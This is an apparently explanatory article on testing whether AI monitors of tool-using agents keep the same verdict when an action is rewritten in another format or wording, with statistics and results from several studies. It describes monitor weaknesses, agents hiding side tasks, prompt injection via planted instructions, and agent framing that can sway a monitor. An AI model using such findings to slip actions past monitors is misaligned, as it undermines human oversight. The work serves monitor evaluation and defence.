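# Do AI monitors give the same verdict when an agent's output changes in form but not in meaning?

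## AI monitors and what it means for two agent outputs to say the same thing

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, which are functions that send email, edit files, move money or run commands on a computer. An AI monitor is another AI system that reads what the agent writes and does, and decides whether to flag it. Some monitors block an action before it happens. Others review the record of a finished run, called its trajectory, and pass suspicious cases to people. An agent can write the same action in many ways, so a monitor's verdict could depend on how the agent wrote the action rather than on the action itself. Researchers test this by rewriting an agent's output without changing its meaning, running the monitor on both versions, and counting how often the verdict changes.

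AI monitors now review some agent actions that people used to review. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a monitor the default approver of commands in its coding agent, Claude Code, on most of its subscription plans. Before that, users reviewed commands by hand and approved 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study with 1,053 paid testers, each session included one approval prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused these commands 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement in which a separate Codex agent grades requests to act outside a restricted environment.

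### What a monitor reads and returns

Suppose a traveller types "Book me two nights at Harbour House from 18 December", and the agent proposes to call a function named reserve_hotel. A monitor that checks this step before it runs may receive the traveller's request, the history (earlier actions and the results that came back), the candidate action, the rationale in which the agent states its reasons, and the tool definitions, which describe what each function does and what arguments it takes. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write this as

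$$y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, T)$$

where $u$ is the request, $H_t$ the history before step $t$, $T$ the tool definitions and $y_t$ the verdict. The candidate action $a_t$ covers both the rationale and the call itself. A monitor that audits finished runs takes the whole trajectory instead.

Some monitors receive only part of this. The one in Claude Code receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the monitor doesn't receive the agent's prose because the agent could use it to persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and doesn't receive tool results because hostile instructions enter through them. Rewording the agent's prose cannot change the verdict of a monitor that never receives it, so a consistency result applies only to the monitor tested and the kinds of input it received.

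The simplest monitor output is a yes or no. Mou and colleagues use three labels (safe, controversial, unsafe), so a yes-or-no verdict depends on how "controversial" is counted. Their strict mode counts it as unsafe. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents sorts cases by severity. Other monitors return a score, which becomes a verdict only when it is compared with a threshold. METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, had its monitors score each run from 0 to 1 and set the threshold so that a monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. For one pairing of monitor and agent, that threshold was 0.12. At that threshold, a rewording that moves the score from 0.03 to 0.10 doesn't change the verdict, but one that moves it from 0.11 to 0.13 does.

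Recall and the false positive rate describe how good a monitor's verdicts are. If a monitor checks 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and flags 17 of the 20, its recall is 85% and its miss rate is 15%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 harmless actions, its false positive rate is 5%. Even at that rate, 49 of its 66 flags are false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Lowering the threshold for flagging can raise recall and the false positive rate but can't reduce either. Anthropic's figures show this trade-off. A fast filter blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. When a slower model re-examined whatever the filter flagged, the false positive rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. Rewording an output can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, so the direction in which verdicts change matters.

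### General-purpose models and guard models

Many monitors are general-purpose language models with a prompt that tells them what to look for. Claude Code's monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it in March 2026. Others are guard models, which are usually much smaller and trained only for classification. Older guard models, such as Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, were trained to label user messages and model replies in chats. Newer ones were trained to label agent actions.

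Chat guards work poorly on some agent actions. Mou and colleagues tested them on steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. Qwen3Guard flagged 1.7% of the unsafe steps and Llama Guard 3 flagged 21.9%. On AgentHarm, where the user's own request is malicious, they flagged 85% and 81%. The likely reason for the gap is that a hotel booking or a bank transfer contains no harmful words and is unsafe because someone other than the user asked for it. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained on agent steps, flagged 89.5% on AgentDojo.

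A monitor can reach high recall by flagging too many harmless steps, though. GPT-4o, given only a prompt, caught every unsafe AgentDojo step, but its accuracy of 56% implies that it also flagged about 62% of the harmless ones. More recent general-purpose models do far better. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 93.9% accuracy for GPT-5.4 on the AgentDojo steps, compared with 95.7% for their own small agent guard.

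### Testing without knowing the right answer

Consistency tests, unlike recall and false positive rate, don't require labelled actions. The idea behind them comes from software engineering. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses the problem that testers often have no practical way to know a program's correct output. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network nobody can check the answer by hand, but if every connection runs both ways, the shortest distance from $x$ to $y$ must equal the shortest distance from $y$ to $x$. The tester runs the program in both directions, and if the distances differ, the program has a bug, even if the tester can't tell which answer is wrong. Similarly, swapping two equations in a system must not change its solution.

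A metamorphic relation states that if two inputs stand in relation $R_i$, their outputs must stand in relation $R_o$. Such a relation may hold only under certain conditions. The route test, for example, is valid only if no roads are one-way. Passing is also weak evidence that a program is correct, since a program that answers "34" to every query passes the route test. Similarly, a monitor that flags nothing never changes its verdict.

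In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language processing with a toolkit named CheckList. Its invariance tests check whether a prediction stays the same after a change that should not matter. When they added random web addresses and user handles to tweets about airlines, five sentiment models changed their predictions on 7% to 25% of the tweets. CheckList also has directional tests, which check whether a change that should matter affects the prediction in the expected way. For example, adding an insult to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. One commercial model failed that kind of test 35% of the time.

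For a monitor, $R_i$ is "these two outputs mean the same" and $R_o$ is "the verdicts agree", so a breach is a flip in the verdict between two outputs that mean the same. Some monitors also flip when they receive exactly the same input again, so experimenters have to subtract the rate of these flips. Establishing $R_i$ is harder, because if the rewrite changed something that should affect the verdict, the monitor may have been right to flip.

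### Grades of sameness

Here is the hotel booking in four forms. JSON is a standard text format for structured data, and most agent benchmarks record tool calls in it.

```
JSON      reserve_hotel {"hotel": "Harbour House", "check_in": "2026-12-18", "nights": 2}
Python    reserve_hotel(hotel="Harbour House", check_in="2026-12-18", nights=2)
Shell     reserve-hotel --hotel 'Harbour House' --check-in 2026-12-18 --nights 2
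Sentence  I will now reserve Harbour House for 2 nights, with check-in on 2026-12-18.
```

The best evidence that two versions are the same is that a program can turn one back into the other. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, rewrote tool calls as Python and as shell commands, parsed each result back, and kept it only if the tool and arguments matched the original exactly. Of 7,182 steps, 6,764 had arguments that a program could parse, and none of those failed the check. The check involves no human or model judgement, but it has gaps. A shell command is all text, so nothing in it shows whether a 2 is a number or a string. Nobody ran the commands, so the check shows that two strings encode the same call, which is slightly weaker than showing that a computer would do the same thing with both. A coding agent also sends its Python or shell line through a general tool that can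 run any code, and a cautious monitor might have grounds to treat the presence of such a tool as relevant. *TOOLROSETTA* therefore includes a control that adds a code-running tool to the tool list but leaves the action unchanged.

The next kind of change leaves the original text intact and adds words around it. Deleting the addition restores the original, but the addition can carry meaning of its own. A remark about the weather in December is irrelevant to whether the booking is safe, but a remark that the traveller has approved the price is relevant, because a monitor is supposed to check authorisation, among other things, and the remark may be false. Whether an added sentence is neutral therefore depends on the monitor's job, and the experimenter has to justify each case separately.

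For code, "same behaviour" is a weaker grade of equivalence than it sounds. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike, so researchers rely on rewriting rules that are meant to preserve behaviour, such as renaming a variable or turning one kind of loop into another. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, implemented 39 such rules from four earlier publications, checked the results by hand, and found that 23 changed what the code did. In the hotel booking example, a loop that books two nights separately puts the traveller in the same hotel on the same dates, but it creates two reservations, each with its own cancellation terms. Even a rewrite that preserves behaviour can remove evidence of what the code is for, such as variable names and comments.

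Reordering two steps preserves meaning only if neither depends on the other. An agent can look up train times and the weather in either order, but it can't book a room before checking the price if the decision to book depends on the price. Ribeiro and colleagues made the same distinction for sentences. Swapping the names changes the meaning of "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" but not of "Is Nicole related to Heather?". Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, proposes reordering tests for agentic systems only "under well-defined constraints".

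For a monitor, two outputs that contain the same steps can differ in meaning if the steps are in a different order. If an agent reads a web page that contains a planted instruction and then makes a booking, the order of those events is the evidence that the page caused the booking. Putting the booking first removes that evidence.

The final result is too loose a standard for the same reason. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests agents by rewording their tasks and counts two runs as equivalent if both reach the required end state, such as a confirmed reservation. That works for judging whether an agent did its job, but a monitor should distinguish between an agent that only made the reservation and one that read the traveller's private messages first.

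The weakest grade is a paraphrase that people or a model judge to be equivalent. The sentence form of the hotel booking is in this grade, since no ordinary parser can recover the call from it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had a language model write such sentences and rejected any that left out an argument value, named the tool, or added a phrase about authorisation or urgency. Another model then tried to reconstruct the original call, and did so exactly for 1,745 of 1,921 sentences. Nearly all the failures were errors by the reconstructing model, such as including a full stop in a value. These sentences were short and written under tight rules, and a free paraphrase of a long rationale could change the meaning much more easily.

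Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, examined 937 apparent failures by hand, and found that only about 62% were real. If that share held for monitors, a measured flip rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of roughly 6%. The share may well be higher for monitors, because some of the false failures came from comparing free-text answers that differed but were both acceptable, and a yes-or-no verdict avoids that problem.

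### Why removing the rationale changes the meaning

Deleting the agent's rationale leaves the tool call unchanged but removes evidence of intent. Demirkiran and Ernstberger include this deletion among their rewrites because a harmful booking is harmful whether or not the agent explains it, so the correct label stays the same. But a meaning-preserving change also has to keep everything that should bear on the verdict, including evidence of intent. For example, an agent might say it is booking two nights at Harbour House because the traveller asked for them, or because a review page told it to book there. The call is identical in both cases, and without the rationale a monitor has to work out the difference from the request and the history, if it receives them.

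Demirkiran and Ernstberger's control supports this reading. They withheld the user's request from one monitor, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and then removed the rationale as well. The monitor's recall on AgentHarm fell by a further 4.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 8.4). When the monitor had the request, removing the rationale did not lower its recall. So the rationale could replace the request as a source of information about intent, at least for this model.

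METR found a larger effect in a different setting, where agents carried out a secret side task during an assigned one. Monitors that could read GPT-5's reasoning caught it in 80% of the runs where it completed the side task, compared with 52% for monitors that could not. The reasoning traces were the model's working notes, which were probably more revealing than the short rationale attached to a tool call.

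Anthropic, by contrast, found that giving its monitor the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching agents that overstepped, which Anthropic attributes partly to the agent's framing influencing the decision. A rationale can inform or mislead a monitor, but either way, removing it leaves the monitor with less information. A changed verdict may be a reasonable response to that loss, but the monitor has no such reason to change its verdict between the JSON and Python versions of the hotel booking.

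## How a consistency test is built and scored

A consistency test gives a monitor two versions of each output and counts how often its verdict flips between them. The experimenter also has to check that the two versions mean the same thing, and to give the monitor the original outputs a second time to measure its noise floor, the rate at which its verdict flips when nothing has changed. Some tests add a placebo, a trivial edit such as trailing whitespace, to measure how often the verdict flips after an edit that small.

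### Choosing and checking the pairs

A test needs both harmful and harmless outputs, because a rewrite can make a monitor miss harmful actions, flag harmless ones, or both. The mix of clear and borderline cases also affects the result. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reworded the safety rules given to AI judges, which are monitors whose verdicts score a benchmark. It left the agents' outputs unchanged, but the same statistics apply when outputs are reworded. The researchers drew 150 clear and 150 ambiguous runs from one benchmark, although only about 10% of its runs are ambiguous. They needed that balance to study ambiguous cases, but it means a flip rate averaged over all 300 runs reflects a harder mix of cases than the benchmark contains.

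A program can check that two formats encode the same tool call, but free text needs another kind of check. Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare each pair of rule texts on six points, including scope, exceptions and the level of risk that counts as a violation. The researchers accepted a pair only if all three agreed on all six points. On the first attempt, 97% of the pairs met this standard, and the researchers regenerated the rest until those did too.

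Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, used a check that takes less work. They reworded mathematical theorems and asked nine models about each version. They treated a rewording as suspect if at least six models got the original right and that rewording wrong. They audited 15 rewordings from one family and found that 7 had changed the meaning. They also applied the check to MathCheck, a published benchmark, and found four bad paraphrases in 129 groups. Removing those four dropped GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

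The same check could work for monitors. If most of them change their verdict on one pair, the rewrite may be faulty. But a person has to read such pairs before they are deleted, because the changes may instead come from a weakness the monitors share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that on the most confident errors of a classifier named Jev, 96% of the verdicts from language-model judges repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have given about 50%.

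### Subtracting the monitor's own noise

Here are the results of an invented test. A monitor read 400 harmful outputs, first in their original wording and then reworded.

| | Reworded: unsafe | Reworded: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Original: unsafe | 310 | 30 |
| Original: safe | 6 | 54 |

The monitor changed 36 of its 400 verdicts when the outputs changed in form, a flip rate of 9%. Running it again on the originals changed 8 verdicts, a noise floor of 2%, so the excess flip rate is 7 percentage points. Recall fell from 85% to 79% because the monitor missed 30 outputs it had previously caught and caught only 6 it had previously missed.

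For a rewrite $T$, Weng and colleagues define the excess flip rate as

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}(T) = P_{\text{flip}}(T) - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

where $P_{\text{flip}}(T)$ is the probability that the rewrite changes the verdict and $P_{\text{jitter}}$ is the probability that two runs on identical input disagree. They estimate it from $n$ outputs as

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{flip}}(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - J_i\right)$$

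Here $F_i$ is 1 if the verdict on output $i$ flips and 0 if it doesn't, and $J_i$ is the share of pairs of identical runs that disagree. Three runs make three pairs. $J_i$ is 0 if all three verdicts match, and 2/3 if one differs from the other two, because two of the three pairs then disagree.

Subtracting the noise floor can change which monitor looks worse. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict on 7% to 9% of cases under each kind of rewording, against roughly 4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-5.4 mini's verdict also changed 6.8% of the time on identical input, which left an excess of 1.1 points that could easily be chance. Claude Haiku's noise floor was 0.7%, so almost all of its changes came from the rewording.

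The subtraction can also hide a real effect. Suppose a monitor flags an output with probability $p$ in its original form and $p'$ after the rewrite, and each run is an independent draw. Then the excess flip rate for that output is

$$p(1-p') + p'(1-p) - 2p(1-p) = (p'-p)(1-2p)$$

If the rewrite cuts the probability of a flag from 0.2 to 0, the excess is −12 points, even though the monitor has stopped flagging the output. An excess near zero is therefore weak evidence of consistency when the noise floor is high, and the change in recall should be reported with it.

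A placebo is a trivial edit, used to separate the effect of a particular rewrite from the effect of making any edit. Demirkiran and Ernstberger added trailing whitespace, which flipped between 0% and 5.2% of verdicts, depending on the monitor and the benchmark. A placebo run includes the monitor's ordinary noise, so experimenters subtract either the placebo's flip rate or the noise floor, but not both. An edit that looks trivial may still carry meaning. Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to the safety rules, which flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. The judges may have taken the additions as a sign that the rules were strict.

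### Measured noise floors

Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, which the user can reduce by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies that ran judges repeatedly and found that they gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% of the time at temperature one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from one to zero cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. The remaining flips probably come from rounding differences and from the way providers process requests in batches. Some models don't let users lower the temperature, so Rao and Callison-Burch had to run GPT-5.6 Luna at temperature one.

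In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) ran three judges three times each on the same agent outputs at temperature zero. A judge's three runs all agreed on 86.6% to 98.8% of outputs, depending on the judge and the question. Agreement was lowest when a judge graded, on a four-level scale, how well an agent had recognised a risk. When the question was whether an action was safe, agreement was 94.0% to 98.8%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a wider spread among four Gemini and Claude judges. All the figures below are for temperature zero.

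| Source | Judge | Measure | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not unanimous over 3 runs (safety verdict) | 1.2% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 2.4% |
| | GPT-5.4 | | 6.0% |
| Weng and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Pairs of runs that disagree | 0.7% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | | 1.1% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | | 5.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | | 6.3% |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | | 6.8% |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | GPT-4o-mini | Flip rate over repeated trials | 2.8% |
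| | GPT-4.1-mini | | 7.9% |
| *Pinned and Still Unstable* | Claude Haiku | Verdict variance per item | 0.13% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 5–10% |

These figures measure slightly different things. If one of three runs gives a different answer to a yes-or-no question, the verdict is not unanimous, but only two of the three pairs of runs disagree. GPT-5.4's 6.0% therefore corresponds to 4.0% of pairs. Shang and colleagues' safety figures are based on 84 outputs, so one more disagreement would change a figure by 1.2 percentage points.

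The table still shows that a more capable model doesn't necessarily have a lower noise floor, since GPT-5.6 Sol's is nearly as high as GPT-5.4 mini's. It also shows that the noise floor varies with the model, the question and the text, so experimenters can't reuse one from another paper. Measuring it doesn't take many runs. When Weng and colleagues doubled their repeats from three to six, no noise floor moved by more than 0.4 points.

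A low noise floor doesn't show that the verdicts are right. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) had an Opus judge grade the same saved outputs five times. The judge gave the same verdict all five times on 98.67% of them, but the paper warns that this doesn't establish agreement with human labels.

### Testing whether the flips are chance

In the invented test, 30 outputs moved from unsafe to safe and 6 moved the other way. The exact McNemar test asks how surprising such an imbalance would be if the rewording pushed verdicts in neither direction. In that case each flip would be like a fair coin toss. With $b$ flips one way and $c$ the other, the two-sided p-value is

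$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

capped at 1. For 30 against 6 it is about 0.00007, so chance alone would produce an imbalance this large about once in 14,000 tests. The 364 outputs whose verdicts stayed the same don't enter the calculation.

McNemar's test detects only whether more verdicts flip in one direction than in the other. If 18 verdicts had flipped each way, the flip rate would still be 9%, but the p-value would be 1. To find out whether flips exceed the noise floor, an experimenter needs an interval around the excess flip rate. In the invented test, with 400 unrelated outputs, that interval runs from roughly 4 to 10 percentage points.

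Papers usually test many monitors and many changes, so some differences will look significant by chance. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran 18 exact McNemar tests to see whether newer or larger judges did better on the same examples. After the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests, only two of the 18 differences remained significant. When each output has more than two versions, Thomas and Thomas recommend Cochran's Q, which generalises McNemar's test.

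All of this assumes that the outputs are independent, but steps from one agent run share a request and a history, so if the monitor's verdict flips on one step, it may well flip on the next. Suppose the 36 flips in the invented test came from six runs with six flips each, and the verdicts moved towards safe in five runs and towards unsafe in one. The test would then have six independent events rather than 36, and the McNemar p-value for five against one is 0.22.

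A bootstrap clustered by trajectory deals with this. The experimenter draws whole trajectories at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many as the original, then recalculates the excess flip rate. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used this method. Weng and colleagues drew whole items together with all their rewordings, 10,000 times, because treating five rewordings of one case as five independent cases makes the interval too narrow. The method needs a reasonable number of clusters. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), which studied clinical agents under repeated runs, had only two or three in some comparisons. It warns that an interval from so few clusters is little more than the range of the data.

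Small effects need large tests. Weng and colleagues give the number of outputs needed to detect an excess of $\delta$ over a noise floor of $p_0$. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, it is

$$n \ge \frac{(1.96\,\sigma_0 + 0.84\,\sigma_1)^2}{\delta^2}, \qquad \sigma_0^2 = p_0(1-p_0), \quad \sigma_1^2 = (p_0+\delta)(1-p_0-\delta)$$

Detecting an excess of 5 points over a 5% noise floor takes 185 outputs. Detecting 3 points takes 477, and detecting 1 point would take about 3,900. Clustering raises all of these numbers. So if a test on 200 outputs finds no effect, there could still be an excess of 2 or 3 points.

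### Why flip rates from different papers cannot be compared

Papers report consistency in several ways, and the same data can give very different numbers. For the invented test they come out as follows.

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 36 / 400 | 9.0% |
| Excess flip rate | 36/400 − 8/400 | 7.0 points |
| Change in recall | (6 − 30) / 400 | −6.0 points |
| Flips among originally correct verdicts | 30 / 340 | 8.8% |
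| Cohen's kappa | 1 − 0.09/0.297 | 0.70 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and it depends on the share of outputs the monitor flags. If the monitor had flagged half the outputs in each version instead of about four fifths, the same 36 flips would give a kappa of 0.82.

The change in error rates is closest to what a monitor's operator wants to know, because it shows how many more harmful actions get through or how many more harmless ones the monitor flags. But verdicts that flip in opposite directions cancel out, so if a monitor starts catching as many harmful actions as it starts missing, its recall stays the same no matter how many verdicts changed.

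Counting flips only among verdicts that were originally correct keeps a monitor's ordinary mistakes out of the metric. Thomas and Thomas did this with 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. At least one rewording flipped Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 41.9% of the theorems and DeepSeek V3's on 4.7%. This selection introduces a bias, however, because some of the selected verdicts were correct by luck, and noise on a second reading can only turn them wrong. The metric therefore needs a separate noise floor, measured on the same selected outputs.

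Other papers use several paraphrases of each output and count the output as flipped if at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. Adding paraphrases can raise this rate but never lower it. *Same Patient, Different Order* makes the same point about repeated runs, noting that a figure measured over five runs can't be compared with one measured over three. If each paraphrase flipped 3% of verdicts independently, five paraphrases would flip 14% of outputs and ten would flip 26%. A noise floor of 3% would grow in the same way. In practice, the same outputs tend to flip repeatedly, so the rise is slower. An at-least-one rate is also closer to a worst case than to an average, which matters when testing for evasion.

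The opposite metric, the share of items a model gets right in every version, falls as versions are added. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 86% of Thomas and Thomas's items correctly but got every version right for only 50% of the theorems. That 50% need not indicate serious inconsistency, because six independent answers at 86% accuracy would all be right only 40% of the time. For DeepSeek V3, with 96.4% accuracy, the same calculation gives 80%, and it scored 82%. Most of the gap between the two models on this metric comes from their difference in accuracy.

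An average can also mislead if it gives groups equal weight regardless of their size. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased chat responses for six guard models, grouped the responses by the guard's original score, and measured the share in each group whose verdict flipped under at least one paraphrase. For the larger Llama Guard 3, this share was 50% for responses it had scored as confidently unsafe, 83% for ambiguous ones and 0.25% for confidently safe ones. The reported average of 44.5% weights the three groups equally, so the share of all responses that flipped could be anywhere between 0.25% and 83%, depending on the size of each group.

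Score changes can reveal more than a flip rate because they include changes that don't cross the threshold. But different monitors' scores have no common scale. A shift of 0.1 would matter a great deal for METR's monitor, whose threshold is 0.12, and much less for a guard whose threshold is 0.5 and whose scores are mostly near 0 or 1.

Papers also differ on what to do when a monitor returns no usable verdict. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed answers on 153 of 735 pairs. The excess flip rate was 7.6% with those pairs left out and 26.6% with each counted as a flip. Yang and colleagues kept only the examples on which both judges gave a readable verdict. The grading script in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* recorded a failed call as "safe", which could make the tested models look safer than they were.

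### Flips near the threshold

If rewording an output moves a monitor's score by at most 0.05, the verdict can flip only when the original score was within 0.05 of the threshold. The flip rate therefore depends on both how far scores move and how many outputs score near the threshold. An operator can lower the flip rate by moving the threshold to a range where few scores fall, but the monitor will still be just as sensitive to wording.

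Verdicts are also noisier on close calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found verdict variance of about 40% on close-call items, far above any judge's rate over all items. In Pinneri and Louizos's experiment, responses with ambiguous scores (between 0.25 and 0.75) had the highest flip rate for four of the six guards. The other two flipped more often on responses they had scored as confidently unsafe, so closeness to the threshold can't fully explain the flips.

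Weng and colleagues checked this using human labels instead of the judge's own score. They called a case ambiguous if its strict and lenient human labels differed. When they kept only the clear cases, the four smaller judges still showed an excess flip rate of 2.7 to 6.5 points under equivalent rewordings. Reporting flips separately for clear and borderline outputs is much more informative than reporting a single rate. A flip on a clear output means the monitor got an easy case wrong in one of the two versions, while a flip on a borderline output may matter little.

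### Why the test also needs changes of substance

A consistency test also has to include edits that should change the verdict, as CheckList's directional tests do, because a monitor that flags nothing would otherwise pass. Rewriting the Harbour House booking call from JSON to a shell command alters most of the characters but should not change the verdict. Changing 2 nights to 20 adds one character, and a monitor that checks actions against the traveller's request should now flag the booking.

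Weng and colleagues formalize the requirement for reworded rules in two principles. The first is that $\Delta_{\text{flip}}(T) \le \epsilon$, for some small tolerance $\epsilon$, under every rewording $T$ that preserves the meaning of the rules. The second is that when the rules change from strict to lenient, verdicts should change in proportion, mostly from unsafe to safe. A judge that ignores the rules automatically satisfies the first principle but fails the second. For a monitor reading agent outputs, the equivalent test of the second principle changes the action itself.

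All five judges passed the directional part of the second test. Switching from strict to lenient rules flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, and 515 of the 516 flips went from unsafe to safe. Under equivalent rewordings, the excess flip rate ranged from −0.8 to 7.6 points. For every judge, the rule change flipped at least four times as many verdicts as equivalent rewordings did. The judges therefore distinguished the two kinds of change, though imperfectly, whereas Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond to both with comparable strength and can't tell them apart.

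Making a judge more consistent can also make it miss real differences in quality. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that pick the better of two answers. With a neutral prompt, the model Qwen2.5-32B stated a preference in 25.8% of comparisons between answers that met the same requirements in different words. A stricter prompt cut that to zero. But when one answer was slightly better, the model picked it only 50% of the time with the stricter prompt, down from 94%, because it called more of those pairs ties.

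Pinneri and Louizos had a similar problem when they trained guards to give every paraphrase the average score of its group. The guards changed their verdicts less often, but partly because they scored everything as safer, and their accuracy on a separate labelled benchmark fell.

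## Experiments that write the same tool call in a different format

Agent benchmarks mostly record tool calls in JSON, but coding agents write most of their actions as code for a general tool to run. A monitor that scored well on JSON calls may therefore have to judge the same action, such as a hotel booking, written as a line of Python or a shell command. Demirkiran and Ernstberger built *TOOLROSETTA* to measure how much the format changes a monitor's verdicts. They say no earlier benchmark had varied how an action is written.

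### The design

The steps come from TS-Bench, the labelled collection that Mou and colleagues built to test TS-Guard. The main experiment uses 1,220 steps from AgentDojo (planted instructions), of which 352 are unsafe, and 718 from AgentHarm (malicious requests), of which 512 are unsafe.

In the original steps, the candidate action is a few lines of text containing the agent's rationale, the tool's name and the JSON arguments. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote only the action and kept the request, the history and the label. In the Python version, the agent passes the original call as a line of code to a tool named execute_python. In the shell version, it passes a command to execute_bash. The prose version replaces the call with one sentence. All three keep the rationale. Every Python and shell version passed the round-trip check, so each could keep the original step's label without anyone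 having to judge its safety again.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger use two placebos. The whitespace placebo adds trailing whitespace, and the wrapper placebo adds a code-running tool, here execute_python, to the tool list. They subtract the wrapper placebo's flip rate from the flip rates of the Python and shell versions, and the whitespace placebo's flip rate from that of the prose version.

Adding the extra tool changed some monitors' verdicts much more often than adding the extra space did. The tool flipped about 4% of the guard ShieldAgent's verdicts on AgentDojo, while whitespace flipped 0.1%. For StepGuard on AgentHarm, the tool flipped about 7% and whitespace 1.8%. An operator who gave an agent a new tool might see verdicts change like this even if the agent never used the tool.

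The results cover eleven monitors. Five are guard models trained for agents: TS-Guard, StepGuard, AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron. Five are general-purpose models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B. The eleventh is Gemini 3.8 Flash again, with the user's request withheld. Two other models, GLM 5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, were so noisy that Demirkiran and Ernstberger report only their noise floors.

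Every monitor ran once on each version, at temperature zero. The general-purpose models received the prompt Mou and colleagues wrote for TS-Bench, and each guard received its developers' prompt. Demirkiran and Ernstberger fixed the protocol and the set of steps before they ran any rewritten version, so they could not choose the comparisons after seeing the results.

### General-purpose models changed few verdicts

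The table gives excess flip rates and, for the shell version, the change in the false positive rate. All figures are in percentage points.

| Monitor | AgentDojo: Python flips | AgentDojo: shell flips | AgentDojo: false positives | AgentHarm: Python flips | AgentHarm: shell flips | AgentHarm: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +3.4 |
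| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +2.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | +1.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.6 | 2.6 | +1.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 | +1.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 1.2 | 1.8 | +1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −5.8 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on all 1,220 AgentDojo steps in JSON, Python and shell form. Under each rewrite, Claude Sonnet 5 missed one unsafe step, out of 352, that it had caught in the original format. The largest change in any error rate for these two frontier models was 3.4 percentage points, for Gemini on AgentHarm, a net difference of about seven harmless steps out of 206. The 95% interval for that change (0.9 to 6.5) excludes zero, but with this many comparisons a few such intervals would exclude zero by chance.

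Qwen 3.8 27B stayed within 0.2 points of the placebo everywhere. But it flagged 35% of the harmless AgentDojo steps in their original format, and the rewrites barely changed that rate.

Unlike the flip rates, the changes in error rates don't have a placebo's effect subtracted. This matters for Llama 4 Maverick, whose recall on AgentDojo rose by 3.4 points under the Python version. The wrapper placebo alone raised it by 3.7 points, so the extra tool is enough to explain the rise.

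Nemotron's false positive rate on AgentHarm fell by 5.8 points under the shell version and 4.9 under the Python version. Its recall didn't fall, so on these figures it didn't miss more harmful steps, though Demirkiran and Ernstberger describe it as more permissive.

The AgentHarm recall figures probably leave out the steps that Mou and colleagues labelled "controversial", even though the paper counts those steps as unsafe. Claude Sonnet 5's recall fell by 2.0 points, with six new misses, when the tool calls were written in Python. Six misses among 512 steps could lower recall by only 1.2 points, but the larger drop would be consistent with recall covering only the 200 or so steps with the clearest "unsafe" label. Small changes in AgentHarm recall therefore reflect different verdicts on very few steps.

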